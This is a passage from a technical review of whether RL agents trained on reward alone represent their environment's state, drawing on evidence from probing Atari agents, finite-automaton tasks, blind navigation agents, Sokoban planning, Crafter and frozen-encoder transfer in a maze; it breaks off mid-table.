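The Pong agent won by the maximum of 21 points, but probes of its features averaged only 0.09 across four categories of variables. Three of these categories are the positions of the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, and their scores cannot have averaged more than about 0.12. The probes therefore failed on the facts that the reward depended on. Since the agent could still play, a low probe score does not necessarily mean that a fact is missing.

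The agent's architecture may explain how both results can be true. Its policy head is a single linear layer on top of the encoder, so the agent's preference for "up" over "down" is a weighted sum of the encoder's features. That sum has to reflect roughly whether the ball will arrive above or below the paddle. A feature equal to the ball's height minus the paddle's height might be enough. But this feature equals 20 both when the ball is at 120 and the paddle at 100, and when the ball is at 80 and the paddle at 60, so no probe, linear or not, could recover either height from it.

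The features might also encode the ball's height to within a few pixels. That would be enough to hit the ball with a paddle many pixels tall, but a classifier that must predict the exact byte would still be wrong most of the time. A probe that predicts position as a quantity scores better the closer its prediction is. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) uses such probes to recover the ball's position almost perfectly from networks that learned to predict Pong's future screens. Appendix E has no comparable test of the PPO agents, so its results don't establish whether their features lack the ball's position or encode it coarsely or relative to other objects.

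Pong is also a poor test of whether training removes information, because the untrained encoder scored only 0.10, which leaves almost no room for the score to fall. Small objects are generally hard to read from random weights. Across all the games, the untrained encoder scored 0.13 on them, against 0.10 for guessing.

In Boxing, the agent outscored its opponent by 93 points on average, but probes scored only 0.12 on its features, compared with 0.30 on those of an untrained network. By the same arithmetic as for Pong, the average score for the boxers' positions cannot have been more than about 0.18. Training therefore made at least some facts about the game harder to read from the features. The positions were hard to read after training, although the agent could hardly have won without information about them.

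In both games, then, the agent has information that the probes miss, but a new linear head could not use it in the form the benchmark requires.

### Montezuma's Revenge: training without reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past a series of hazards before earning any points, and the PPO agent averaged zero. Probes did very well on the untrained encoder's features, scoring 0.68. After training, they scored 0.07, slightly worse than guessing.

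When the reward is always zero, the correct value of every screen is zero and no action is better than any other. Many versions of PPO also add a small bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which pushes all actions towards equal probability. An agent can meet both conditions by producing the same outputs for every screen. In the two-weight model of the lamp, training could achieve this by shrinking either the encoder's weight or the head's. If only the head's weights had shrunk in this agent, the features would have stayed readable. The probe result suggests that the encoder's weights shrank instead.

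Anand and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Many units may have stopped responding to any screen, or the features may have undergone the kind of rank collapse that Kumar and colleagues described. In either case, training removed information, since an encoder it had left unchanged would still score 0.68. This happened even though neither loss penalizes keeping that information.

It is still poor evidence that agents keep *what the reward needs*, because there was no reward to favour some facts over others. The same problem affects Venture, Pitfall and Private Eye, where the agents averaged 0, 0 and −10 and probe results for the trained features fell most of the way to chance. Together with Montezuma's Revenge, these games account for more than half of the total gap between untrained and trained features. Without them, untrained features average 0.35 and trained ones 0.29, so reward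 training still does worse, but by about half as much.

### Tennis: the exception

Tennis has much the same variables as Pong: two players, a ball and two scores. Yet in Tennis, probe scores rose from 0.25 for an untrained network to 0.66 for the trained agent, even though that agent lost by 4.3 points on average. Training on reward alone can evidently make facts about the screen much easier to read from an agent's features, but neither the agent's skill nor the type of game predicts when this will happen.

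The Tennis figure is higher than the supervised network's score of 0.61, which was supposed to be the ceiling. A supervised network scored 0.81 on Tennis frames from random play, so the 0.61 probably reflects a training problem or something unusual about the agent's play.

The agent's habits could also have helped the probe, because Appendix E used only frames from a trained agent and lacked the random-play check used in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. But habits can't be the whole explanation, since the untrained encoder scored 0.25 on the same frames.

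### Has later work repeated the result?

No one seems to have published a repeat of Appendix E. Researchers have continued to use AtariARI for its original purpose. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024), for example, compares self-supervised encoders on 19 of the games, using frames from random play.

Much of the material needed for a repeat has been public since before the benchmark. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games, along with recordings of their hidden activations and the console's memory. For some algorithms they also released the network from before training, which would supply the baseline. In an agent trained on Seaquest, they found a unit in the third convolutional layer that responded strongly to patches of the screen showing a submarine. Training on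 reward had produced something close to a detector for one kind of object, although a single example does not show how common such units are.

A repeat study would need to cover several algorithms and layers, because a result for one PPO encoder may not hold for DQN, or even for another layer of the same agent. Halvagal and colleagues found that in Pong, PPO grouped screens by action most strongly in the later layers that belong to the policy, while DQN arranged its features differently.

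The closest work from 2026 bears directly on what an untrained encoder contains, though it uses no labelled facts. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so only the layers after them learned. Five such agents finished with scores between +16 and +20 in Pong, but they took at least 8.9 times as many steps to draw level with the opponent as an agent that also trained its encoder.

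Random features can therefore hold enough information for expert play in Pong, even though linear probes read almost nothing from an untrained encoder in that game. Norton's encoder output 3,136 numbers computed from four stacked frames, while the one in AtariARI output 256 computed from a single frame. Despite this difference, the contrast supports the interpretation that the probes in Pong missed information that was there.

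Norton also counted how many of the 64 units in the first trained layer were *live*, meaning their average output was above a small threshold. In the version of Pong without random delays in the controls, agents with a frozen encoder had one to three live units, while agents with a trained encoder had 58 to 64. Silencing the live units of the frozen-encoder agents cut their scores to −21, the worst possible. In one agent, three live units were enough to predict the agent's value estimate almost perfectly.

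A layer with only three live units is narrow in the strict sense, because no linear probe could read four independent quantities (the ball's two coordinates and the height of each paddle) from three numbers. One possible explanation is that Pong's reward needs only three features and that training found them. Norton at first concluded something similar, that the number of live units tracks a game's complexity, since it was higher in Breakout (19 to 26) and Space Invaders (about 42).

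Four months later, Norton's *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) withdrew that conclusion. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every screen receives no training signal and cannot recover. This is likely to happen when a layer's inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary, because a randomly placed unit is then either on for every screen or off for every screen. Pong's inputs are like this because its bright background hardly changes. Norton kept the game, reward and random encoders the same but subtracted the average screen from every frame, and the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63.

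In that experiment, the number of live units depended heavily on how far the layer's inputs lay from zero, which has nothing to do with what the reward requires. Subtracting the average screen also sped up learning in Pong. All the frozen-encoder agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained encoders on ordinary screens. Without the subtraction, none had reached 18 after 50 million steps. In Breakout, the frozen encoder's average training score stayed about 200 points or more behind the trained encoder's, with or without the subtraction. Training the encoder on reward clearly adds something in Breakout that random features do not provide in usable form.

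Neither study corrects Appendix E, because the number of live units does not measure which facts an agent represents. An agent with 60 live units could still not represent the opponent's score. Norton does show that a narrow layer can have a cause other than the reward, which an untrained baseline for the encoder alone would not reveal.

### Saliency maps and the opponent's paddle

Many studies of Atari agents use *saliency maps* instead of probes. A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and others alter the image and record how the output changes. A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output's score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

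Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that such a map can mislead. For a PPO agent trained on Pong, the map highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent played sensibly. But when they made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing, the agent could not catch the ball.

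Pong's opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's position indicates the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents as using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. They built a version in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which breaks the link. Agents' scores drop when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently, although the game is no harder for a human. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same reliance in a network that received the positions as numbers instead of pixels. After pruning, that network still scored 21 with 37 parameters.

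In ordinary play, the ball's height and the position of the opponent's paddle predict the reward about equally well, so the reward does not determine which of them the network has to encode. A probe could also mistake one for the other on frames from normal games.

The map accurately located the influential pixels, but it could not show what the network computed from them. Researchers have often drawn conclusions that their maps cannot support. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally tested only 7 per cent of the claims they based on saliency maps.

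Beylier and colleagues try to make saliency analysis more rigorous by adding up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, averaging it over a fixed set of screens, and tracking the result through training. They also compare these patterns with the agents' behaviour. In one experiment they built three versions of Pong: the usual game, one with a second ball that never affects the reward, and one in which hitting the second ball also earns reward. To test which ball the agents preferred, they ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, then repeated the test with the colours swapped. They conclude that the reward shaped the agents' saliency patterns and strategies.

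The unrewarded ball is much like the lamp in the small room, because the agent sees it constantly and never gains by responding to it. Low saliency would show that the ball hardly affects the agent's choice, but not whether it is absent from the features, hard to read from them, or readable but unused. Probing for the ball's position in both the trained encoder and an untrained one would come much closer to answering that.

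### Probing for reward or action

A probe can also predict something about play instead of a fact about the screen. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether a reward occurs in a given state and which action an expert would take there. The expert actions came from recordings of a fully trained DQN agent.

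Their encoders learned from recorded play without seeing the game's rewards. They froze each encoder, ran both probes on nine Atari games, and then trained a new head on the game score for 100,000 steps. Encoders with better reward probe results tended to produce better play after this training, and the rank correlation was statistically significant. The best encoder had a reward F1 of 0.70 and reached 96 per cent on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100. The encoder with the lowest reward F1, 0.53, reached 24 per cent. The action probe predicted play less well, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for two ways of averaging the scores.

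These probes take little compute and don't require access to the console's memory. Zhang and colleagues note that the reward probe can't rank encoders when the task is too easy, for instance when rewarded screens look so distinctive that even an untrained encoder separates them.

The action probe would be almost circular for an agent that has already learned from reward. The agent's linear policy head already computes its preferred action from its features, so a second linear layer could learn to do the same, however narrow those features were. The Pong agent in Appendix E would very likely pass such a test despite scoring 0.09 on the state of the game. Reward and action probes measure whether features suit one reward, so a narrow encoder and a broad one can score equally well.

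## When does reward alone teach an agent the state of its world?

Probes mostly recovered less about the game from Atari agents after they were trained on the score than before. Yet some agents trained on a single reward contain maps of houses they have never seen, or plans for future moves. To find out why these agents differ, it helps to start with a task small enough that researchers know its true state at every step and can compute the best possible score.

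### Steering a hidden automaton

*When Does Reward Teach State?* builds such tasks from finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, some of which count as accepting. It reads one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and that symbol. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of getting to choose the symbol; otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain, but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. An agent with memory could always work out the state from the symbols, but it is not directly trained to do so.

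Parity is the simplest example. The automaton has two states, even and odd, for the number of 1s so far, and even is the accepting state. In an episode of six steps, the environment might first draw a 1, which makes the state odd. The agent picks 0 and the state stays odd. The environment then draws 1, 1 and 0, so the state changes to even, returns to odd and stays there. The agent controls the last step and must pick 1 to finish on even. An agent that had lost track of the state would get this right only half the time.

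The mod-k counter treats the symbols as the digits of a binary number and accepts if k divides that number. Its state is the remainder so far, and a new digit b turns remainder m into the remainder of 2m + b. With k = 3, the digits 1, 0, 1 make the number 5, which has remainder 2. No single digit leads from remainder 2 to remainder 0, but adding a 0 and then a 1 does, since the number is then 21. An agent at remainder 2 therefore has to plan two digits ahead as well as track the remainder.

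The best possible success rate comes from working backwards from the end. If c is the chance that the agent controls a step and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, then with r steps remaining

V(q, r) = c · max V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · mean V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where the maximum and the mean run over the symbols a, and V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. In parity, perfect play always wins when the agent controls the last step and wins half the time when it doesn't, so the optimum is 0.75. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. The study reports every reward as a fraction of the optimum in this way.

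A linear probe on the agent's features separately measures the agent's knowledge of the state. The *probe gap* is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

To check that the agent's type of network could represent the state, the study first trained a GRU to predict the true states directly. A GRU is a recurrent network that carries a vector of numbers from step to step as its memory. The trained network predicted the state with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. When an agent with a GRU fails to learn the state from reward, the cause is therefore not a lack of network capacity.

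### What A2C and PPO learned

Agents trained with A2C, a simpler forerunner of PPO, learned almost nothing. On parity they earned 0.66, no better than random play, with a probe gap of 0.01. On mod 3 they earned 0.51, against 0.48 for random play, with a probe gap of 0.02. PPO did better on both, earning 0.79 with a gap of 0.13 on parity and 0.96 with a gap of 0.34 on mod 3. The supervised network's gaps, the largest shown to be possible, were about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on mod 3. A PPO agent could therefore play mod 3 almost perfectly with a linear probe gap little more than half the largest shown to be possible.

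More training helped A2C on mod 3 but not on parity. With five times as much training, its reward on mod 3 rose to 0.95 and its probe gap to 0.34. On parity, it still played at random and the probe still found nothing.

The study then raised k. As a reference, it trained PPO agents with an auxiliary loss for predicting the true state and compared their probe gaps with those of agents trained on the reward alone.

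| k | Reward, PPO alone | Probe gap, PPO alone | Share of the reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The decline is uneven, and each row averages only five runs that often differed widely. At k = 11, though, agents trained on reward alone learned about a third as much as agents with the auxiliary loss. The missing knowledge also hurt their performance, since agents with the auxiliary loss earned about 0.89 on that task.

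### Automata that never forget

The number of states does not explain which tasks are hard. Parity has two states and is hard, while an automaton that checks for three consecutive zeros has four and is easy. Parity and most of the counters are *permutation automata*, meaning that no symbol ever merges two states. In parity, a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves both unchanged, so every past symbol continues to affect the present state. In the mod-2 counter, by contrast, the state is just the last digit, so an agent can forget everything before it.

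To test this explanation, the study generated 153 new automata and trained five PPO agents on each. It counted an automaton as failed if the probe achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the other 50. A nonlinear probe gave nearly the same result. These rates do not describe automata in general, because the sample deliberately included many permutation automata with little room for steering, which are rare among random automata.

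The reward probably arrives too late to teach the agent which early choices were good. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent does now, so the present choice affects the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps to go, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. This calculation applies to an agent that has not yet learned to respond to later symbols, so it explains why learning starts slowly but does not prove that learning is impossible.

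Changing the timing of the reward supports this explanation. When the agent also received a reward at every step for moving to a state with a higher V, the probe gap rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3, about as high as with the auxiliary loss. The test does not fully isolate the effect of timing, because the added reward is computed from the hidden state and so carries information about it.

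The same difficulty appears in automata that people use. The automaton that validates the check digit in a product barcode has 20 states and is a permutation automaton. Agents trained on it had a probe gap of only 0.03, although a supervised network learned its states perfectly. Seven automata extracted from records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, were not permutation automata, and PPO learned all of them.

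### High reward without the state

An agent that earned a high reward without representing the state would be the clearest example of a narrow representation. Such agents were rare in the study, and most agents that lacked the state played badly. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, only 2 had an average reward of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. Another 26 automata reached 0.85 and passed the probe, so the state was readable from the agents' features in 26 of the 28 cases where they played well.

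This may be partly because the tasks offer few shortcuts. In Pong, the opponent's paddle reveals the ball's height, but with random symbols there is no substitute for keeping count. Shortcuts become available when the agent has more control. In an eight-step version of mod 7 where the agent controls 80 per cent of the steps on average, a policy that remembers only the last four symbols can earn 0.96 of the optimum.

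The opposite mismatch was more common. For 21 of the 153 automata, the probe could read the state but the reward stayed below 0.85. In a task that requires the sequence to end in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 and the reward was only 0.41. On a similar task, pushing five agents' activations along the state's direction changed the preferred action as predicted in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random pushes. Two of the five agents responded no more to these pushes than to random ones, so they may not have used the state.

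### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without sight or touch to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading. Their reward at each step was the reduction in their distance to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route, minus 0.001. They received a reward of 2.5 for stopping at the goal.

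The agents reached the goal 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never visited, but they depended on memory to do so. When Wijmans and colleagues restricted the network to the current observation, it almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory could span about a thousand steps.

The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe could detect from their memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. A larger decoding network could also reconstruct a floor plan of the area around the agent's route. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when it used the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same route. Because this decoder has many layers, the result shows that training added information about the layout, but not that a simple head could extract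 it.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory was useful by copying it into a second agent, which they had trained to start from such memories, and sending that agent from the same start to the same goal. The first agent scored 62.9 and the second 85.0 on a measure that gives 100 for always taking the shortest path and 0 for failing. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed open floor that the first had never walked on. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored only 13 points lower, so not all of the gain came from the memory. An untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one.

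When an agent wandered around a loop and came back, the map in its memory was less accurate for the loop than for the rest of its route. The claim about narrow features predicts this kind of selective loss, because a fruitless detour is irrelevant to reaching the goal. The memory as a whole is still rich.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets around a small walled grid. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent rewarded for getting boxes onto targets and completing levels. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. Its recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it runs three rounds of computation before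 each move.

The experimenters probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both concern the future, so the experimenters learned the right answers only at the end of the episode. A linear probe on the last layer's 32 numbers for a single square predicted the agent's four directions of movement with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.84. A probe on the square's raw contents scored 0 for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth.

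That comparison is weaker than one with an untrained network, which would at least mix in information from neighbouring squares. But Bush and colleagues also probed the agent at intervals during training and found that most of the improvement came early. The network's design alone would not produce that improvement.

They then changed the plans inside the network. In 200 purpose-built levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for stepping onto the first square of the long route. The agent then took the long route and solved the level 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random directions of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, 56 to 81 per cent of the time,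 but still far more often than with random directions. This is much stronger evidence than the memory transplant that an agent uses its representations, because it changes the original agent's behaviour.

The plans were often incomplete when the agent had to move. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that contains another box. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. With 14 squares, it first had to stand still for three steps, which gave it nine more rounds of computation. During the wait, the decoded plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the agent then pushed the first box out of the way. At first, the features lacked a consequence of the next move that the network had not yet had time to work out.

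### Is it enough that the reward requires memory or planning?

The blind agents and the Sokoban agent could not have earned their rewards by reacting only to what was in front of them. Perhaps, then, an agent learns about the hidden state of its world from reward when earning that reward takes memory or planning.

A comparison with sighted agents gives this idea some support. An agent that can see the walls has less reason to remember them, and the evidence that it does remember them is mixed. When Wijmans and colleagues applied their map decoder to an agent with a depth camera, the decoded floor plans overlapped with the true ones slightly less than those decoded from an untrained network (40.1 against 42.9 per cent). On a second measure, which gives equal weight to open and blocked floor, the trained agent did better (61.8 against 53.1 per cent).

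Parity shows that a need for memory is not sufficient. No agent can beat random play there without tracking the count in some form, yet A2C never learned to. The agents in ForageWorld, a simulated foraging task, are a less artificial example. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, placed PPO agents with a recurrent network in a 96 by 96 grid, of which they could see only the nearest 9 by 11 squares. The agents had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The reward on each step was

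0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

which is 0.5 when all four levels are above 5 and −0.3 when all are below. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse.

Linear decoders could read the agents' position relative to the starting point from their memory, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues present this as planning-like structure that emerges without an explicit world model. But the agents had also been trained with an auxiliary loss for predicting their own position. Without that loss, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Knowing their position would have helped the agents earn more reward, but they did not learn it from reward alone, at least in a form that a linear decoder could read.

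The blind agents received their position as an input, whereas the ForageWorld agents had to work out theirs by adding up their movements. Keeping this running total is much like tracking the state of a permutation automaton, since two different positions stay different after the same move unless something blocks the way. Both tasks, tracking position and tracking the automaton's state, may be hard to learn from reward for the same reason, although no one has tested this.

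The ForageWorld agents' behaviour suggests that they remembered something about each food patch and used it. In a statistical analysis of 7,978 choices between patches, they favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. The analysis does not identify which features they remembered.

### Knowledge without memory in Crafter

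Memory is not always necessary either. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent without memory on this reward. The agent saw only its immediate surroundings, inventory and condition.

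Researchers edited one part of an observation at a time and recorded how the value estimate changed, instead of using probes. An agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. If the value function reflected this rule, its estimate should be highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe are present. This held in 95.6 per cent of 3,483 situations, compared with 25 per cent expected from a random ordering of the four cases. The equivalent figure for iron ore and a stone pickaxe was 87.7 per cent. The estimate was higher for a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than for an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of situations. Nearby water usually added most to the estimate when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

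These edits show that the observed facts affect the value estimate, but not which internal features represent them or whether the policy uses them. The agent could observe all of the facts, so it needed no memory to take them into account. It did have to learn how they combine, because a diamond adds 1 to the return only if the agent can collect it. Whether the return depends on a fact therefore seems to matter more than whether the fact requires memory. Parity and ForageWorld show that training must also be able to connect the fact with the reward.

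Even then, the network may learn a substitute for the true state. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so an accurate value estimate depends on which ones the agent has already completed. Without a memory, the agent cannot keep a record of them, but its inventory fills up as it completes more. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories between an early and a late scene in the same episode and changed nothing else. In 89 per cent of episodes, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes. The substitute sometimes makes the estimate wrong. An agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, yet with stone in view, the estimate was typically lower when the agent had the pickaxe than when it did not.

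## Do frozen features help when only the reward changes?

Features that serve one reward well may be of little use for another, and the cleanest test is to change only the reward. If an agent stays in one maze and only the goal moves, the images and the effects of its actions stay the same, so a poor result is better evidence of how the first reward shaped the features. An agent that moves from Pong to Breakout may fail simply because the images are unfamiliar to its frozen encoder.

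### One maze, 173 goals

Wang and colleagues ran this test in a 15-by-15-pixel maze. The image shows the walls and the agent but not the goal, which can be in any of 173 places. The agent moves one pixel at a time, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and has 100 steps before it restarts from a random place.

The researchers froze a DQN agent's encoder once the agent had reached its first goal in 100 episodes in a row. They then trained a new head for each of the 173 goals, including the original one. Each head had two hidden layers of 64 units and was given 100,000 steps to learn to reach its goal.

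The theory of state abstraction suggests that such an encoder might lose the difference between squares that have the same action values. Suppose that, in an open part of the maze, one square is three steps left of the goal and one below it, and another is one step left and three below. Both are four steps from the goal. From either square, moving up or right shortens the route by one step, and moving down or left lengthens it by one. Each action therefore has the same value in both squares, and DQN could give the squares identical features without any error in its value estimates. If the goal then moves to the point midway between the two squares, the agent has to go right or down from the first and left or up from the second, so no head could choose correctly in both from identical features.

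The researchers tested 30 encoder designs, which differed in activation function and in whether they had an auxiliary loss. They trained each design five times, giving 150 encoders and 25,950 encoder-goal pairs. The baselines were an agent that learned each task from scratch, one with a frozen random encoder, and one with no encoder, whose head worked directly on the pixels. Each agent's score was the sum of its average returns over the whole of training, so agents that learned faster scored higher.

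### Near goals and distant goals

Ordinary encoders, which used ReLU and learned from the reward alone, gave negative transfer overall: learning from scratch was faster.

The average does not show how strongly the results depended on the new goal's similarity to the original. Wang and colleagues ranked the goals by how closely the best routes to each matched the best routes to the original goal. Many ReLU encoders beat learning from scratch on dozens of the most similar goals, but fell well below it as the goals became less similar. On the least similar goals, they did nearly as badly as the agent that worked directly on the pixels. Encoders with 640 features instead of 32 earned more reward but showed the same pattern, so a shortage of features does not explain it.

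We would expect this if training had kept the distinctions that the first goal required and neglected others. But comparison with a frozen random encoder is a fairer test of whether training removed anything, and the random encoder was not competitive. Training on one goal therefore made the features more useful in general, even if they remained poor for distant goals. In the Atari probes by Anand and colleagues, however, training usually made facts harder to read from the features. Both results can hold because only one fact changes in the maze, the agent's position, and the reward depends on it.

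### A different activation function

The researchers also tried encoders that ended in a *fuzzy tiling activation*, or FTA, which Pan, Banman and White designed to produce sparse features, meaning that only a few are active at once (*Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, 2019). Updating the estimate for one state then changes only a few of the head's weights, so it is less likely to spoil the estimates for other states.

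FTA sorts a number into bins and outputs one feature per bin. Pan and colleagues give the example of four bins of width 0.25 covering the range from 0 to 1. Here 0.3 falls in the second bin, so the output is (0, 1, 0, 0). Hard bin edges would prevent learning, because a slight change in the number usually leaves the output unchanged and gives training no signal. FTA therefore lets a number partly activate nearby bins. If the edges extend by 0.1, the number 0.3 also partly activates the first bin, which is 0.05 away, and the output becomes (0.95, 1, 0, 0).

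In the maze, the encoder's last layer computed 32 numbers. ReLU turned these into 32 features. FTA sorted each number into 20 bins between −2 and 2, which gave 640 features. Typically, only three of the 20 features for each number were active. The two encoders had the same number of trainable weights.

Almost all the FTA encoders, including those trained on the reward alone, beat an FTA network that learned from scratch. They did about as well on distant goals as on near ones, although ReLU encoders were better on the goals most similar to the original. Changing the activation function made a bigger difference than adding any of the auxiliary losses.

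The FTA result shows that training on a single reward does not by itself make features useless for other goals. The FTA and ReLU networks learned from the same reward in the same maze, but only the ReLU features failed on distant goals. The reward may still have contributed to that failure, though its effect depended on the activation used in the last step of the encoder.

It is less clear why FTA helped. ReLU maps both −0.5 and −1.5 to zero, while FTA puts them in different bins, so FTA may preserve distinctions that ReLU erases. Or both encoders may contain the same information, but a new head can learn from it faster in the form FTA produces. Frozen transfer alone can't distinguish these explanations.

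### What the auxiliary losses added

Wang and colleagues tested eight auxiliary losses, one at a time. Some trained the encoder to support predictions of the next features, the agent's coordinates or the immediate reward. Others trained it to reconstruct the image or to learn the values of goals that the agent was not pursuing.

With ReLU, the best auxiliary loss was learning the values of five extra goals, at the four corners and the centre of the maze. It turned the overall result from negative to positive, but no auxiliary loss made ReLU features transfer to the least similar goals. With FTA, learning the values of the same five goals made transfer worse. Predicting *successor features*, a discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter in future, produced some of the best FTA encoders and some of the worst ReLU ones.

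Predicting the reward generally didn't help, perhaps because a DQN agent already has to learn where the reward is. Reconstructing the image generally didn't help either, which is more surprising, because an encoder that allows a full reconstruction must have kept the agent's position. A likely explanation comes from an earlier version of the project, the master's thesis *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties* (Wang, 2020), which used linear probes on encoders trained in a similar maze. Adding the reconstruction loss made the agent's position harder to read with a linear probe, even though a decoding network could rebuild the image.

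Most of the other auxiliary losses in the thesis made the position easier to decode from the features than training on the reward alone did. Transfer with frozen features also worked better in the thesis than in the later study. Most encoders did well compared with learning from scratch, and the auxiliary losses had an advantage on the hardest new goal. The results therefore depend on details of the set-up, even when the mazes are closely related.

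Wang also tried a more drastic change of reward. In a task called Picky Eater, agents learned to collect green fruit in a small grid that also contained red fruit, and then had to collect red fruit with a frozen encoder. By a measure described below, the features learned from the reward alone were specialised to the green task. A linear probe could read the fruits' colours more easily when the encoder was also trained to value red fruit or to reconstruct the image. As with the ball in Pong, training on the reward alone left colour less readable than it could have been, even though the agent had to tell green fruit from red.

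Features can transfer very well when training uses other signals besides a single reward. *RAIL* (2026) trains a pair of encoders so that a policy learned from a teacher's observations also works from a student's more limited ones. In three environments, the researchers froze both encoders after one task and trained a new policy for a second. The student did almost as well as when they trained the whole system directly on the second task. The method also aligns the two encoders with each other, so its success is weak evidence of what they would have learned from reward alone.

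### Linear heads

With a linear head, no frozen encoder in the maze beat learning from scratch, whichever activation function or auxiliary loss Wang and colleagues used.

A linear head can only add up weighted copies of its features, so 32 features and a constant give it at most 33 independent patterns of value across the maze's 173 places. It therefore cannot represent many value functions, even if the features identify every place perfectly. The 640 FTA features do not have this limit in principle, but they failed too. Wang and colleagues suggest that reusable features may form in earlier layers, and that even a small nonlinear head can combine them in ways a linear one cannot.

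Sathish (2025) studied a related obstacle. A linear learner in a 4 by 4 grid received one of two sets of features, both of which identified the agent's position. The learner barely improved with the set in which the features of different positions were strongly correlated (0.89 on average), but it quickly learned short routes with the other set (−0.07 on average). Both sets contained the same information, so the difference came from how easily the learner could use it.

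DQN has little reason to avoid such correlations, because its own head adjusts to them as training goes on. Sathish therefore added a penalty to the DQN loss:

total loss = DQN loss + λ · (average correlation between the features of two randomly chosen states)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After this training, linear heads learned well from the frozen features in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. They also coped with slight changes to the rewards. The failure of linear heads in the maze is thus no proof that the reward leaves too little information in the features, since a change to their arrangement can make linear transfer work elsewhere.

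### Six properties of the encoders

To find out what distinguished the encoders that transferred well, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 steps of random play to measure six properties of each encoder.

| Property | What a high score means | Level in the best encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change gradually as the features change | High |
| Dynamics awareness | Consecutive states have more similar features than random pairs | Medium to high |
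| Diversity | States with similar values still have different features | Medium to high |
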